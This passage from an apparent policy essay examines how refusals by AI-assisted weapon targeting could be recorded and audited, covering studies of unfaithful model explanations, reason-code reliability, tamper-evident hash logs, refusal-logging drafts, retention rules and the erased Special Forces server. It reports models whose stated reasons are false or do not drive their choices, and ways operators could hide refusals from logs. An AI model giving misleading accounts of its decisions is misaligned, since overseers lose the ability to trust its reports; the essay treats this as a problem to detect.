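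Other experiments are more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps to predict its next decision. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

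(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 78 per cent, the score is 8 ÷ 30, or about 27 per cent. Scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, so the explanations contained real information. They also predicted behaviour better than explanations written by other models, including stronger models.

But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five of the models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car hit four men or swerve it into four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model swerved into the men. In a targeting log, the first answer alone would look like a principled refusal to act. A reviewer would need the second answer to see that the principle had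 not determined the choice.

A model's written reasoning can also affect the outcome. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that whether four open-source models refused varied much less once their written reasoning was fixed. How much the reasoning matters depends heavily on the model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a study of 16 models, found that fewer than 18 per cent of the stated steps were necessary for the answer in general-purpose models. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, 74 to 88 per cent were necessary on five of six tasks.

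The experiment closest to a denial record is in Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Six small open models each chose between candidates with short profiles, then named a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile, such as a date of death. Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. As a control, he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

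When three of the models chose among four candidates, adding the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more than adding an irrelevant sentence as a control did (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect could not be confirmed with the other three models, or with the first three when there were six candidates. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false because the "missing" fact was already in the profile the model had been given. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect on the candidate the model had named than on one it had not mentioned. Without the control, some of that effect would have looked like evidence for the stated reason.

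None of these experiments involved weapons, and most used models smaller or older than today's best, so the percentages do not apply to a targeting system. The experiments do show that a plausible reason can omit something that influenced the decision, contradict the input or fail to predict the next decision. A generated reason is therefore weak evidence of why a system refused, and it belongs in a separate field labelled as generated text, alongside code M1 and the model's version. The statement "I declined because a school is nearby" should not be coded as P1 unless a separate check measured the distance.

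A reviewer can test such a reason as Rastogi did, by rerunning the request without the school and, as a control, without some irrelevant detail. If only removing the school changes the outcome, that supports the stated reason. Each version needs several runs because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns, models do not always behave the same way twice. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. Making the reason field compulsory can also increase the number of false reasons. In a pilot with three models, Rastogi found that asking for a reason of this kind raised the share of answers containing one from 20.8 to 72.5 per cent, while the proportion of specific reasons that were false stayed about the same. In a more dependable design, ordinary software checks the model's proposals against explicit rules and writes the reason code.

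### How code lists fail

People still choose some codes, mainly for vetoes and "other", and those codes are the most likely to become unreliable. BankersOnline's *ACTION AUDIT*, written for American banks, describes clerks who have to select reasons for a loan officer's decision when the officer has not written his reasons down. A sergeant who fills in the codes for a colonel's vetoes at the end of a shift would also be guessing. The person who makes the decision should choose the code when making it.

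Overuse of "other" is the easiest failure to find. A reviewer can track how often each unit uses it per month, as a share of all its codes, and read the free text. The proposed list has no code for friendly troops near the target, so if many entries mention them, the list needs one. A unit that never uses "other" is also worth checking, because its staff may be ticking the closest code when none fits, which Regulation B does not allow lenders to do.

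Operators also learn which code is safest for them. They can enter "a required measurement is missing" (D1) without implicating anyone, but "protected site within the minimum distance" may lead a reviewer to ask who proposed a strike beside a clinic. Software can catch some wrong codes by comparing them with the recorded measurements. For example, D1 cannot be right if the record contains the distance that was reported missing. Comparing operators can reveal others. If one person cites data quality for 70 per cent of vetoes and colleagues with similar missions cite it for 20 per cent, a reviewer should watch video from a sample of that person's vetoes.

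Drift in meaning is harder to notice because every entry looks reasonable. Staff might at first use P1 only for clinics, then a year later use it for schools and bakeries too, so the P1 count triples although nothing on the ground has changed. One way to detect this is to keep 50 old cases with agreed codes and have current staff code them again every six months. Any deliberate change in a definition should get a new version number.

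The most general test is to have two people code the same sample independently, without seeing the original codes. Percentage agreement is misleading when one code is very common, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

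Suppose two coders each sort 100 vetoes into "data quality" and "civilians". They agree on data quality 80 times and on civilians 5 times, so observed agreement is 85 per cent. The first coder chose data quality 90 times and the second 85 times, so they would agree by chance 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32, a much weaker result than 85 per cent suggests. Of the 20 vetoes that at least one coder put under civilians, they agreed on only 5.

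There appear to be no public figures on how consistently military reason codes are assigned. Young reports a test in which three automated methods judged whether the same 10,276 language model answers had acknowledged a hint. The overall rates they found differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for one type of hint kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was as low as 0.06. Even an apparently simple category like "mentions the hint" can produce little agreement, so a military should test its reason code definitions on real cases before relying on totals.

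High agreement does not prove that the codes are right, since two coders who trust the same outdated map will make the same mistake. Disagreements are often more informative. If most are between D1 and D2, staff cannot tell a missing measurement from an imprecise one, and the list needs clearer definitions or a single code for both.

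## Hashing assessments so that later changes show

Suppose an officer had overridden the refusal in the truck case and the strike had killed the four people nearby. Someone with access to the database could change the civilian estimate from four to the limit of two, and the strike would appear to have followed the rules. One defence is storage that nobody can rewrite, but outsiders then have to trust the equipment and its operators. Tamper-evident storage doesn't prevent changes, but it lets a reviewer detect them. Ojewale and colleagues accept either kind of storage for the audit trails of language models.

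No public rule appears to require armed forces to make their denial records tamper-evident. The basic methods for doing this are more than thirty years old and take little computing power, so the main uncertainty is how well they suit records of refusals.

### From one hash to a signed root

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different documents that share one. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, used hash functions to build a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert or remove an entry unnoticed. Their method and later improvements to it give five steps for denial records.

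1. Hash the assessment. Software writes the record in one fixed format, because an extra space would change the hash, and then computes the hash. Each video file gets its own hash, which goes into the text record, so the text protects the video as well.
2. Chain the records. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so a change to one record alters the hashes of all later ones.
3. Combine the hashes in a tree. At set times, software hashes the records' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. This last hash is the root.
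4. Sign the root. The unit signs with a private key, a secret number that only it should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
5. Lodge the root with a party that the unit does not control, such as an inspectorate or an ally, which returns a signed receipt giving the time.

A toy function shows how the chain works. Let each record be a two-digit number. To get the next hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new record and keep the last two digits. Starting from zero, the records 12, 30 and 45 give the hashes 12, 14 and 43. If someone changes the first record to 13, the hashes become 13, 21 and 92, and a reviewer who had noted the final 43 can see that something has changed. But a forger who also changes the second record from 30 to 23 gets 13, 14 and 43, so the final hash still matches. With a secure cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find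 such a compensating change.

A hash chain does not protect against the people who keep it, because they can alter one record and recompute all the later hashes in seconds. The forgery shows only if somebody else already holds one of the original hashes, so the fifth step matters most.

Checking a record takes fewer steps in a tree than in a chain, where a reviewer may have to follow every record between the one in question and the nearest hash that an outsider holds. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) showed that a tree reduces the work from N steps to log₂ N. With 1,048,576 records (2²⁰), the reviewer needs the record and 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records would add one more hash. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes total 640 bytes, which the jammed ten-kilobit link from the earlier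 example could carry in about half a second. The reviewer hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 20 hashes, combines that result with the second, and so on up the tree. If the last result matches the lodged root, the record was in the log when the unit lodged the root.

A unit might still lodge an honest root on Monday, rewrite Monday's records overnight and lodge a new root on Tuesday. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree for auditors who do not trust the log-keeper. The log-keeper must prove on demand that a given record is still there and that the present log is consistent with the one auditors saw earlier, so Tuesday's log must contain all of Monday's records unchanged. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, the system handled more than 1,750 events a second, or about 150 million a day. Hashing speed would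 therefore be unlikely to limit even a log of every object that targeting software dismisses.

An outside party might also misbehave by showing a parliamentary inspector one version of the log and an ally another. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this equivocation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. The inspector and the ally can detect it in one phone call by comparing the roots they received.

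Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without a central party, in which the document's hash selects the witnesses who must sign it. A forger has to keep altering the document until its hash selects only accomplices. If a third of possible witnesses are corrupt and the scheme requires 40 signatures, the forger needs about 3⁴⁰ attempts, or 12 billion billion. An alliance that used three witnesses for secret records would get almost no protection, because a forger would need only 27 attempts on average.

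How soon the unit must lodge a root depends on when somebody might want to change a record. Haber and Stornetta call a document "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody has the knowledge or motive to alter it until long after its creation. Most refusals are like this because nobody knows on the day which of them will matter, so lodging a root once a day would probably be enough. After an override, the operator may see bodies on the screen within a minute and want to change the record, so the system should lodge the hash of the override, and of the refusal before it, within seconds.

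### Guessing what a hash hides

An outside party that holds only hashes should learn nothing about the records, but short records are easy to guess. Suppose a record consists of one of 40 reason codes, one of 1,000 map cells and a time of day to the nearest second. There are

40 × 1,000 × 86,400 = 3,456,000,000

possible records. An enemy who steals the list of hashes can write out each possible record, hash it and look for a match. A machine that tests a billion a second finishes in under four seconds. Some enemies need even less time. One who saw the drone overhead knows the map cell and roughly the minute, which leaves 40 × 60 = 2,400 possibilities.

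Real denial records have more fields, but many are predictable, such as the rule set and the software version. To make guessing impractical, the unit can add a random secret to each record before hashing it. A secret of 16 random bytes has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and the same machine would need about 10²² years to try them all. The unit keeps the secret with the record and gives both to an authorised reviewer, who can then recompute the hash. The reviewer sees the whole record unless the unit uses more elaborate proofs that reveal only one fact.

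Each record needs its own secret. If the unit used one secret for a whole day, a reviewer who received a single record could guess all the others. The tree creates a similar risk because one of the 20 hashes in a proof normally belongs to the neighbouring record. If that record had no secret of its own, a reviewer with permission to see one refusal could work out the next.

### Records that nobody made

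Hashing can reveal changes to the records in a log, but it cannot reveal that a record was never written. If the software refuses a strike and writes nothing, every hash will still match. This is a bigger problem for refusals than for strikes, because a refusal leaves no damage to show that a record should exist.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes the most relevant published design, intended for AI systems that refuse to generate text or images. The system must log each request before evaluating whether it is safe. It then logs one outcome (a denial, a generated result or an error) that refers to the request. If the system conceals a refusal by leaving out the outcome, the request remains in the log without one.

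For weapons, the corresponding check is:

requests = approvals + refusals + escalations + errors + cases still open

A day with 1,000 requests might have 700 approvals, 180 refusals, 90 escalations, 20 errors and 10 open cases. Each request should count once, under the software's first answer, and abstentions should count as refusals. If the software escalates a request and a colonel approves it, the request still counts as an escalation, and her approval is a later entry. A strike that the software approves and the operator vetoes still counts as an approval.

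A reviewer can then break down the totals. The 90 escalations must equal the sum of those that officers approved, turned down, left to expire or have not yet answered. The 700 approvals must equal the sum of the shots, vetoes, technical failures and approved strikes still pending. The shots should also match the number of missiles missing from the aircraft, but no such physical count exists for refusals.

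The totals can balance even if the log is wrong. If request 17 has two outcomes and request 18 has none, the sum is still correct, so software should match each outcome to its request. Developers could also label refusals as errors, and a busy unit could leave awkward cases open indefinitely. Reviewers should sample the errors and ask about any case still open after its deadline.

The check also fails to detect the deletion of a request together with its outcome, as Kamimura acknowledges, because both sides of the equation fall by one. Sequence numbers reveal such deletions. If the log goes from request 2290 to 2292, request 2291 is missing, and renumbering the later requests would change hashes that the outside party already holds. But removing the newest records leaves no gap. To make this detectable, the unit can lodge the latest request number with each root, and lodge a root every hour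 even if there were no requests. Each hour without requests then has a signed record that there were none, and the unit has to explain any missing root.

None of this helps if the software never logs the request. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, deals with a similar problem by making logging a condition of use. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?* that it uses the kind of tree Crosby and Wallach described. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling published the specification for version 2.0 in December 2021. Major browsers reject certificates that come without proof of logging, so issuers have a strong reason to log them. A weapon could likewise stay locked until the log has issued a number for the strike. But the lock would not ensure that refusals are logged, because a refusal takes effect while the weapon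 stays locked.

An operator could keep refusals out of the log by testing a strike request on an unlogged copy of the assessment software, adjusting it until it passes, and sending only the final version to the real system. The log would then show one request and one approval. To make this harder, the component that holds the rules of engagement should issue the request numbers and refuse to assess any request without one. Planners still need to test hypothetical strikes, so the software should log those too and label them so that they are left out of the daily totals.

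Reviewers can also use evidence from outside the log, such as radio traffic or recordings of the operator's screen, to look for omissions. If 5 per cent of requests are missing from the log and a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen requests from screen recordings against it, the chance of finding at least one missing request is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. This works for requests that pass through a console, but requests that software makes and refuses entirely on board a drone may leave no outside evidence.

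### The Internet-Drafts on AI refusals

Kamimura's proposal builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and registers it with a separate service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues limit SCITT's stated scope to software supply chains for simplicity but say it works for other kinds of statement. They also acknowledge that transparency does not prevent issuers from being dishonest.

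Two other drafts are relevant to refusals by AI agents. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) covers test attacks on software that governs agents. The operator runs a published set of attacks, then signs a file with the exact error message for each refused attack and the complete event log, so that anyone can check that the forbidden action does not appear in the log. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) covers records of agents' actions and assigns the log to an "evidence custodian" independent of the operator.

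| Document | Standing | Date | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | Proposed Standard, with IETF consensus | June 2026 | No expiry date |
| Kamimura, version 04 | Individual draft | 24 October 2026 | 27 April 2027 |
| Sabey, version 02 | Individual draft | 21 July 2026 | 22 January 2027 |
| Emirdag, version 00 | Individual draft | 13 April 2026 | 15 October 2026 |

Anyone may submit an individual draft, and the IETF has not endorsed any of these three. All of them aim to become informational documents rather than standards, and there is no IETF standard for AI refusals that a military contract could cite. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of his design. His own organisation has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft.

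Kamimura's design would also need changes before a weapon could use it. It has no outcome for escalation, although it allows human review to delay an outcome. It treats two outcomes for one request as a failure of data integrity, so an ordinary override, such as a refusal at 09:41 followed by an approval at 09:49, would look like a corrupted log. An army could avoid this by logging the override as a new request linked to the first.

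The draft forbids storing the original prompt and keeps only its hash. That makes sense for requests for illegal images, which no one wants to archive, but weapons logs need the original request because a reviewer cannot judge a refusal from the hash alone.

Its protection against guessing is also weak. Kamimura's *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, an early version of the draft, notes that salting (adding random data before hashing) is no longer required. The current version instead suggests access controls, query rate limits and limited retention. These measures help while an attacker has to query the log, but not once the attacker has a copy of it.

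Sabey's approach could be useful for acceptance tests. An army could publish a set of forbidden strikes, run them against the software in simulation and have an outsider check the signed results. Each run uses a new seed, a value that determines the identifiers in the log, so the operator cannot present an old run as a new one. But the operator attests to its own run, and the format does not tie the results to a particular version of the software. A supplier could therefore test a strict version and deliver a looser one. A reviewer also cannot learn from the results about refusals in actual use.

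### Sealed engagement records for a treaty

The idea of hashing weapon records predates all of these drafts. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed it in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which advocates limits on military robots. Their proposed treaty would ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells, but allow remotely controlled and semi-autonomous ones. New software could turn an allowed weapon into a banned one, and inspectors cannot realistically prove that no such software exists. Gubrud and Altmann therefore want to verify afterwards that a human controlled a particular attack.

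1. The operator's console records the data on display, the commands, a video that includes the operator's hands, and codes for the responsible operator and commander. The codes might be on physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box" on the console computes a hash of the record from just before the order. The name reflects the fact that the box's hardware and software are open to inspection. It stores the hash with the time of the order, and the two together form a "use of force identifier".
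3. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores its time with a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its identifier to this box.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically visit to check the boxes and download the identifiers. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the record and compares it with the hash.

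This division of custody is sensible for strikes, because the state keeps its secrets and the treaty organisation can still detect altered records. But Gubrud and Altmann present it as a first sketch, and they only assume that states would accept the inspections. Their claim that a thief would get no useful intelligence from the organisation's database holds only for the hashes, since nobody can guess a video bit for bit. Each identifier includes a time, so the thief would learn when and how often the state uses force.

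Gubrud and Altmann require a commander to hold fire if the available information is too poor to judge the target, and an operator to refuse a system that lacks proper controls. But their boxes create an identifier only for an attack. A fairly simple change would extend the scheme to refusals at the console. The box would create the identifier when someone requests force instead of when someone orders the shot.

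Refusals on board the weapon are harder to cover. A glass box can detect a missile launch independently of the weapon's software, but it can record a refusal only if that software reports it. Inspectors would also rarely have grounds to ask for the record of a strike that never happened.

States would also have less reason to accept the wider scheme. Under the original proposal, records help an innocent state rebut accusations about a strike, but states are rarely accused of not attacking. A treaty is therefore more likely to cover refusals that a human overrode, since these end in an attack and the original scheme already seals a record of it. The sealed period would have to start early enough to include the refusal. If the operator overrides a refusal after eight minutes, a record of only the last 60 seconds will miss it.

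### False inputs, stolen keys and lost drones

A valid hash proves that a record has not changed since someone sealed it, but the record may have been false to begin with. If the drone's camera misses two of the four civilians, the software will seal an estimate of two. A programmer could also make the software log lower numbers than it calculates. The best partial remedy is to hash the video as it leaves the camera, before any other software processes it. The unit then cannot replace the video unnoticed. An analyst can count the people in it, though a decoy that fools the camera will probably fool the analyst too.

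Someone who steals a signing key can sign false records, and a unit that wants to forge its own records already has the key. Records whose hashes reached an outside party before the theft remain trustworthy. Bayer and colleagues showed for signatures in general that if an outside timestamp proves a signature existed when only the key's owner could have made it, a later theft of the key does not invalidate the signature. It is often hard to establish when the theft happened. If an enemy captures a drone, it is safest to assume that anything signed after the last confirmed contact could be forged.

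Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a method in the late 1990s that limits the damage. After each entry, the machine uses a one-way function to derive a new secret key from the current one, then erases the current one. Someone who captures the drone finds only the latest key and cannot derive earlier keys from it, so they can forge new entries but not alter old ones undetected. A trusted party that kept the first key can recompute all the others and check the whole log. The captors could still delete the most recent entries, which is another reason to lodge the latest request number frequently.

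Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Haber and Stornetta cited MD4 as a practical example that seemed reasonably secure, but cryptographers had broken it by the mid-1990s. Bayer and colleagues propose timestamping each record together with its old certificate, using a stronger method, before the old method fails. They corrected Haber and Stornetta's earlier advice to renew only the certificate, which does not help if the hash function itself is broken. Renewal therefore requires the original record and is impossible once that record has been deleted.

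Hashing cannot correct a drone's clock, and an outside receipt shows only the latest time the drone could have made a record. To establish the earliest time, the record needs to include something nobody could have known before then. For example, an inspectorate might issue a random number at 09:00 for the drone to include in its first record. If a root covering the refusal reaches the inspectorate at 09:42, the drone must have recorded that refusal between those times, whatever its clock showed.

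Chaining messages between machines can show whether an officer's "no" reached the drone before a shot, which a 42-minute window cannot. If the officer's answer contains the hash of the drone's request, the answer must have come after the request. If the drone's record of the shot contains the hash of that answer, the drone had already received the answer when it made the record. Gubrud and Altmann instead compare the times from the two glass boxes, which works only if the difference between the clocks is smaller than the interval between the order and the shot. With chaining, though, a drone that leaves the answer out of its record would appear never to have received it.

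Loss of contact widens all these windows. A root with a 64-byte signature takes less than a tenth of a second to send on the ten-kilobit link, so even a drone with a poor connection can send one every minute. If the drone is shot down, headquarters can prove that records existed up to the last minute but cannot recover their contents from the hash. The drone should therefore also send the text of each refusal.

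A drone that keeps radio silence to avoid detection can't send its log or the hashes until it lands. A crew that reaches it first could replace the whole log before anyone outside has seen a hash, unless the drone uses changing keys of the kind Schneier and Kelsey described. If the drone never returns, the record of its refusals is lost. A unit could also report a drone as destroyed to hide its log, so reviewers should check whether missing logs are unusually common after disputed strikes.

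An investigator might run the stored input through the same software and compare the hash of the new result with the sealed one. For simple rule-checking software, a mismatch would be a warning sign. Language models and the agents built on them often choose their output partly at random, so a mismatch in their results is not evidence of tampering. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of security research, notes that identical starting states can lead to radically different actions. Even two refusals that differ by a single word have completely different hashes.

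The sealed output remains the best evidence of what the model did, and it should be sealed with the model version, the settings and any random seed. Reruns can show how typical that output was. If a model refused a strike once but refuses in only 3 of 20 reruns, the refusal was probably due in large part to chance. The record may be genuine even if the model never refuses in 20 reruns, because a model that refuses 10 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of producing no refusals in 20 runs.

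## How long records are kept, and where

A sealed hash is of little use once somebody has deleted the record it was meant to verify. Whether a denial record still exists when an investigator asks for it depends on its retention period (how long the keeper must hold it), its custody (who stores it, who may read it and who could delete it) and any preservation orders (instructions to stop routine deletion). Any one of these can fail while the others work. Suppose an officer overrode the refusal in the truck case and the strike killed the four people nearby.

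- Retention fails if the unit overwrites video after 30 days and the families' lawyer writes on day 45. Nobody broke a rule, but a preservation order has nothing left to protect.
- Custody fails if the rules require ten years and an order is in force, but the only copy is on a server that the operator's own unit runs, and a technician there wipes it.
- A preservation order fails if it reaches the commander but not the program that deletes expired files every night. The period was reasonable and the custodian honest, yet the file is gone by morning.

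### Periods in existing rules

No public rule appears to set a retention period for denial records. The nearest rules differ enormously.

| Rule | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US general records schedule | Captured network traffic | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Logs of civilian high-risk AI systems | At least six months |
| US general records schedule | Cybersecurity event logs | 30 months |
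| US military records schedules | Main records of combat operations | Generally permanent |
| Rome Statute | Prosecution of war crimes | No time limit |

The EU's six-month retention requirement for logs does not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts.

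The American schedule lets agencies destroy captured network traffic after three days but has them keep cybersecurity event logs for 30 months. Captured traffic is bulky because it is a full copy of what passed over a network, while event logs are compact. A 2021 White House memorandum split the 30 months into 12 in active storage and 18 in slower, cheaper storage. The same reasoning suits a drone, whose bulky video can be deleted sooner than its small text records.

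US agencies may not destroy a federal record unless an approved schedule allows it, so in principle they should keep a denial log that no schedule mentions. In practice, how long they keep it depends largely on who classifies it. An IT manager might treat it as an event log and delete it after 30 months, while a military historian might treat it as a record of combat and keep it permanently. An army should decide how to classify the log before it fields the system.

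The lack of a time limit on prosecuting war crimes does not oblige anyone to keep evidence. A prosecutor may bring a case after 30 years, but only with whatever records remain.

### The period each inquiry needs

A record is useful to an inquiry only if it survives until somebody asks for it, and then until a preservation order takes effect or an investigator has a copy. Both delays can be long. *Operation NORTHMOOR Executive Summary*, a British military police document released by the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, describes a Special Forces raid of 16 February 2011 that killed four members of one family. Official accounts describe the killings as self-defence, while relatives allege they were unlawful. Lawyers began to bring claims about British operations in Afghanistan in July 2013, and in March 2014 the military police merged the outstanding allegations into one investigation,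 Operation Northmoor.

If the raid had left a log that was kept for six months, the log would have been deleted in August 2011. If it had been kept for 30 months, it would have lasted until August 2013, a month after the first claims but seven months before the investigation began. The police were still trying to copy a relevant server in 2016, five years after the raid, and the public inquiry held hearings about that server in December 2023, nearly 13 years after the raid.

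The periods below are inferences from delays of this kind.

| Inquiry | Likely delay | Useful minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Unit's review of a mission | Hours or days | 30 days |
| Search for faults across many refusals | A year or more | 2 years |
| Complaint or civilian-harm inquiry | Weeks to several years | 10 years |
| Criminal investigation | Possibly decades | No fixed end |

The fault search needs two years of records because snow and foliage affect recognition software, and an analyst has to compare two winters to tell whether winter conditions or a faulty update caused a problem. The ten-year period for complaints is twice the five years that passed between the raid and the attempts to copy the server.

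Hardly anyone complains about a strike that did not happen, so the importance of a refusal may not be clear until later. For example, if an operator whose request was refused in March orders an unlawful strike in October, the earlier request shows what his commander should have known. Militaries should therefore keep the text of a refusal for as long as they keep the records of strikes by the same unit and system.

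### A storage budget

Suppose each denial record is 5 kilobytes and a headquarters logs 1,000 events an hour. That rate is the American goal for targeting decisions, so it is a high estimate for refusals, abstentions and escalations alone. Attaching 60 seconds of video at 10 megabits per second would add 75 megabytes to each record.

| | Text only | Video |
|---|---|---|
| One event | 5 kilobytes | 75 megabytes |
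| One hour | 5 megabytes | 75 gigabytes |
| One day | 120 megabytes | 1.8 terabytes |
| One year | 44 gigabytes | 657 terabytes |

A year of text fits on a cheap memory stick, and 25 years of it take up about 1.1 terabytes, so storage costs are no reason to delete it. Video is 15,000 times larger, at 657 terabytes a year, but a defence ministry could afford to store even that. Bandwidth and privacy are stronger reasons to delete video.

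Some of the video is also duplicated. A thousand one-minute clips recorded in an hour add up to almost 17 hours of footage, so some must overlap unless they come from at least 17 cameras. If five drones produced all the events, storing each drone's continuous feed once would take 22.5 gigabytes an hour instead of 75, and each record could point to a time in the feed.

These figures suggest three tiers:

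1. Keep the text of every denial record as long as the main records of combat operations, together with the rule sets, code lists and software versions it refers to.
2. Keep all video for 90 days. At 1.8 terabytes a day, this takes 162 terabytes, which the system continually overwrites.
3. If a trigger applies within the 90 days, move the video to the same long-term storage as the text.

Four events should trigger the protection of records. An override is the easiest to handle because software can detect it and immediately protect the video, including video of the refusal before it. A report of civilian harm should protect every record from the area around that time, not just those of the strike, because a drone may have refused to attack the same house an hour earlier. A complaint should do the same, whether it comes from a resident, a lawyer or a soldier. The fourth event is the loss of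 friendly troops or equipment, because the enemy launcher responsible may be one that the software declined to attack.

Most complaints will still arrive after the video has been deleted. Keeping all video for 30 months would take more than 1,600 terabytes, and that period would still have ended before Operation Northmoor began. Keeping one still image with each record would take far less storage. At 200 kilobytes each, the stills would add less than 2 terabytes a year. A reviewer could use one to count the people beside the truck, but not to see whether a fifth person was walking towards it. The system should also keep a random sample of the remaining video so that the archive doesn't contain only cases that went wrong.

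If triggers and sampling together save 1 per cent of the clips from deletion, ten years of records will take up about 250 terabytes, compared with 6,570 terabytes if every clip is kept. Even so, the stills raise privacy concerns, and a force that operates over cities might reasonably keep them for less time than the text.

### The erased Special Forces server

A preservation order failed in Britain in 2016. *Chair's update* (2025), from the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, sets out the allegation that somebody forensically erased a UK Special Forces server (ITS1) as part of a cover-up to obstruct Operation Northmoor. The Inquiry has not yet published a finding on the allegation.

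The fullest public account comes from the BBC, which drew on the logbook of the lead investigator, Major Jason Wright. Wright wanted to use police powers to seize the server, but his superior told him not to. After months of stalemate, Special Forces proposed to move the server's contents to a new system and then hand over the old machine. The police agreed on the written condition that nobody modify or delete any data during the move, and a staff officer accepted this in writing. After further delays, Special Forces told the police that a contractor had run a program called SDelete across the server.

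When a user deletes a file, the computer normally marks the space as free, and specialists can often recover the contents until new data replaces them. SDelete overwrites that free space, so it erased material that users had deleted earlier, which an investigator looking for a cover-up would want to see. Nobody can tell from the server itself what those files were.

The contractor said that erasing deleted data first saved time because the data then did not have to be migrated. This is technically plausible, and two contract documents from the Inquiry's exhibits suggest how it could happen innocently. Joint Force Command's *RFQ028 Data Storage Transition Strategy* (2016) defines a successful migration as one that transfers all "defined, valid data". Joint Force Command's *RFQ028 Transition Plan* (2016), approved a month later, makes the contractor responsible only for moving such data. On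 an ordinary reading, files that users have deleted are not valid data, so a contractor could meet those criteria and breach the police's condition with the same command. The plan calls its approach "non-destructive", but explains this as the ability to restore a service quickly during an outage. The connection to ITS1 is likely but unproven, because the published pages of these documents do not name it.

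The explanation leaves open why nobody stopped the contractor, even though the police had set their condition for this migration. The military police called the deletion a "direct disobeyance to our demands to preserve the data in its entirety", according to The Independent. Wright wrote that it was either an error or communication failure within Special Forces headquarters, or a deliberate attempt to keep the data from the police. He also noted that headquarters staff had wiped a laptop in 2010, the day before the police could collect it. The earlier incident makes an innocent explanation harder to accept, but does not establish what happened in 2016. According to Forces News' *Royal Military Police told take no action over special forces data deletion*, the Inquiry heard that the police were told to "take no action" over the deletion. The Ministry of Defence told the BBC that it would await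 the Inquiry's outcome before commenting further.

Some of the data may survive. The ministry had told the Inquiry that no backup drives existed, but during the December 2023 hearings somebody offered the Inquiry's team access to them. With help from the Defence Serious Crime Command, the Inquiry seized drives holding terabytes of ITS1 data from Special Forces locations. Its team made a secure master copy and a working copy, then found suitable computers and vetted staff. The technical examination was still going on in March 2026, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* (2026). How much data the Inquiry can recover depends on how Special Forces made the backups. An ordinary backup contains a deleted file only if it was made before the deletion, whereas a copy of the whole disk may also include the remains of files deleted earlier.

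Custody and the preservation order both failed here, although no retention period had expired. The organisation under investigation controlled the server, and its promise did not restrain the person operating it. A preservation order for denial records should therefore be addressed by name to everyone who can delete the data, including contractors. It should require a complete copy before any migration or repair, and a list of all backups. The storage system can enforce part of this with a lock that its deletion program has to check and that only somebody outside the unit can release. The lock will not stop an administrator from overwriting the whole disk, so the copy is the more valuable safeguard.

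### The wreck in Zaporizhzhia

A weapon that destroys itself cannot be relied on to preserve its own records. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had chosen the target. Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, so the public account comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and experts.

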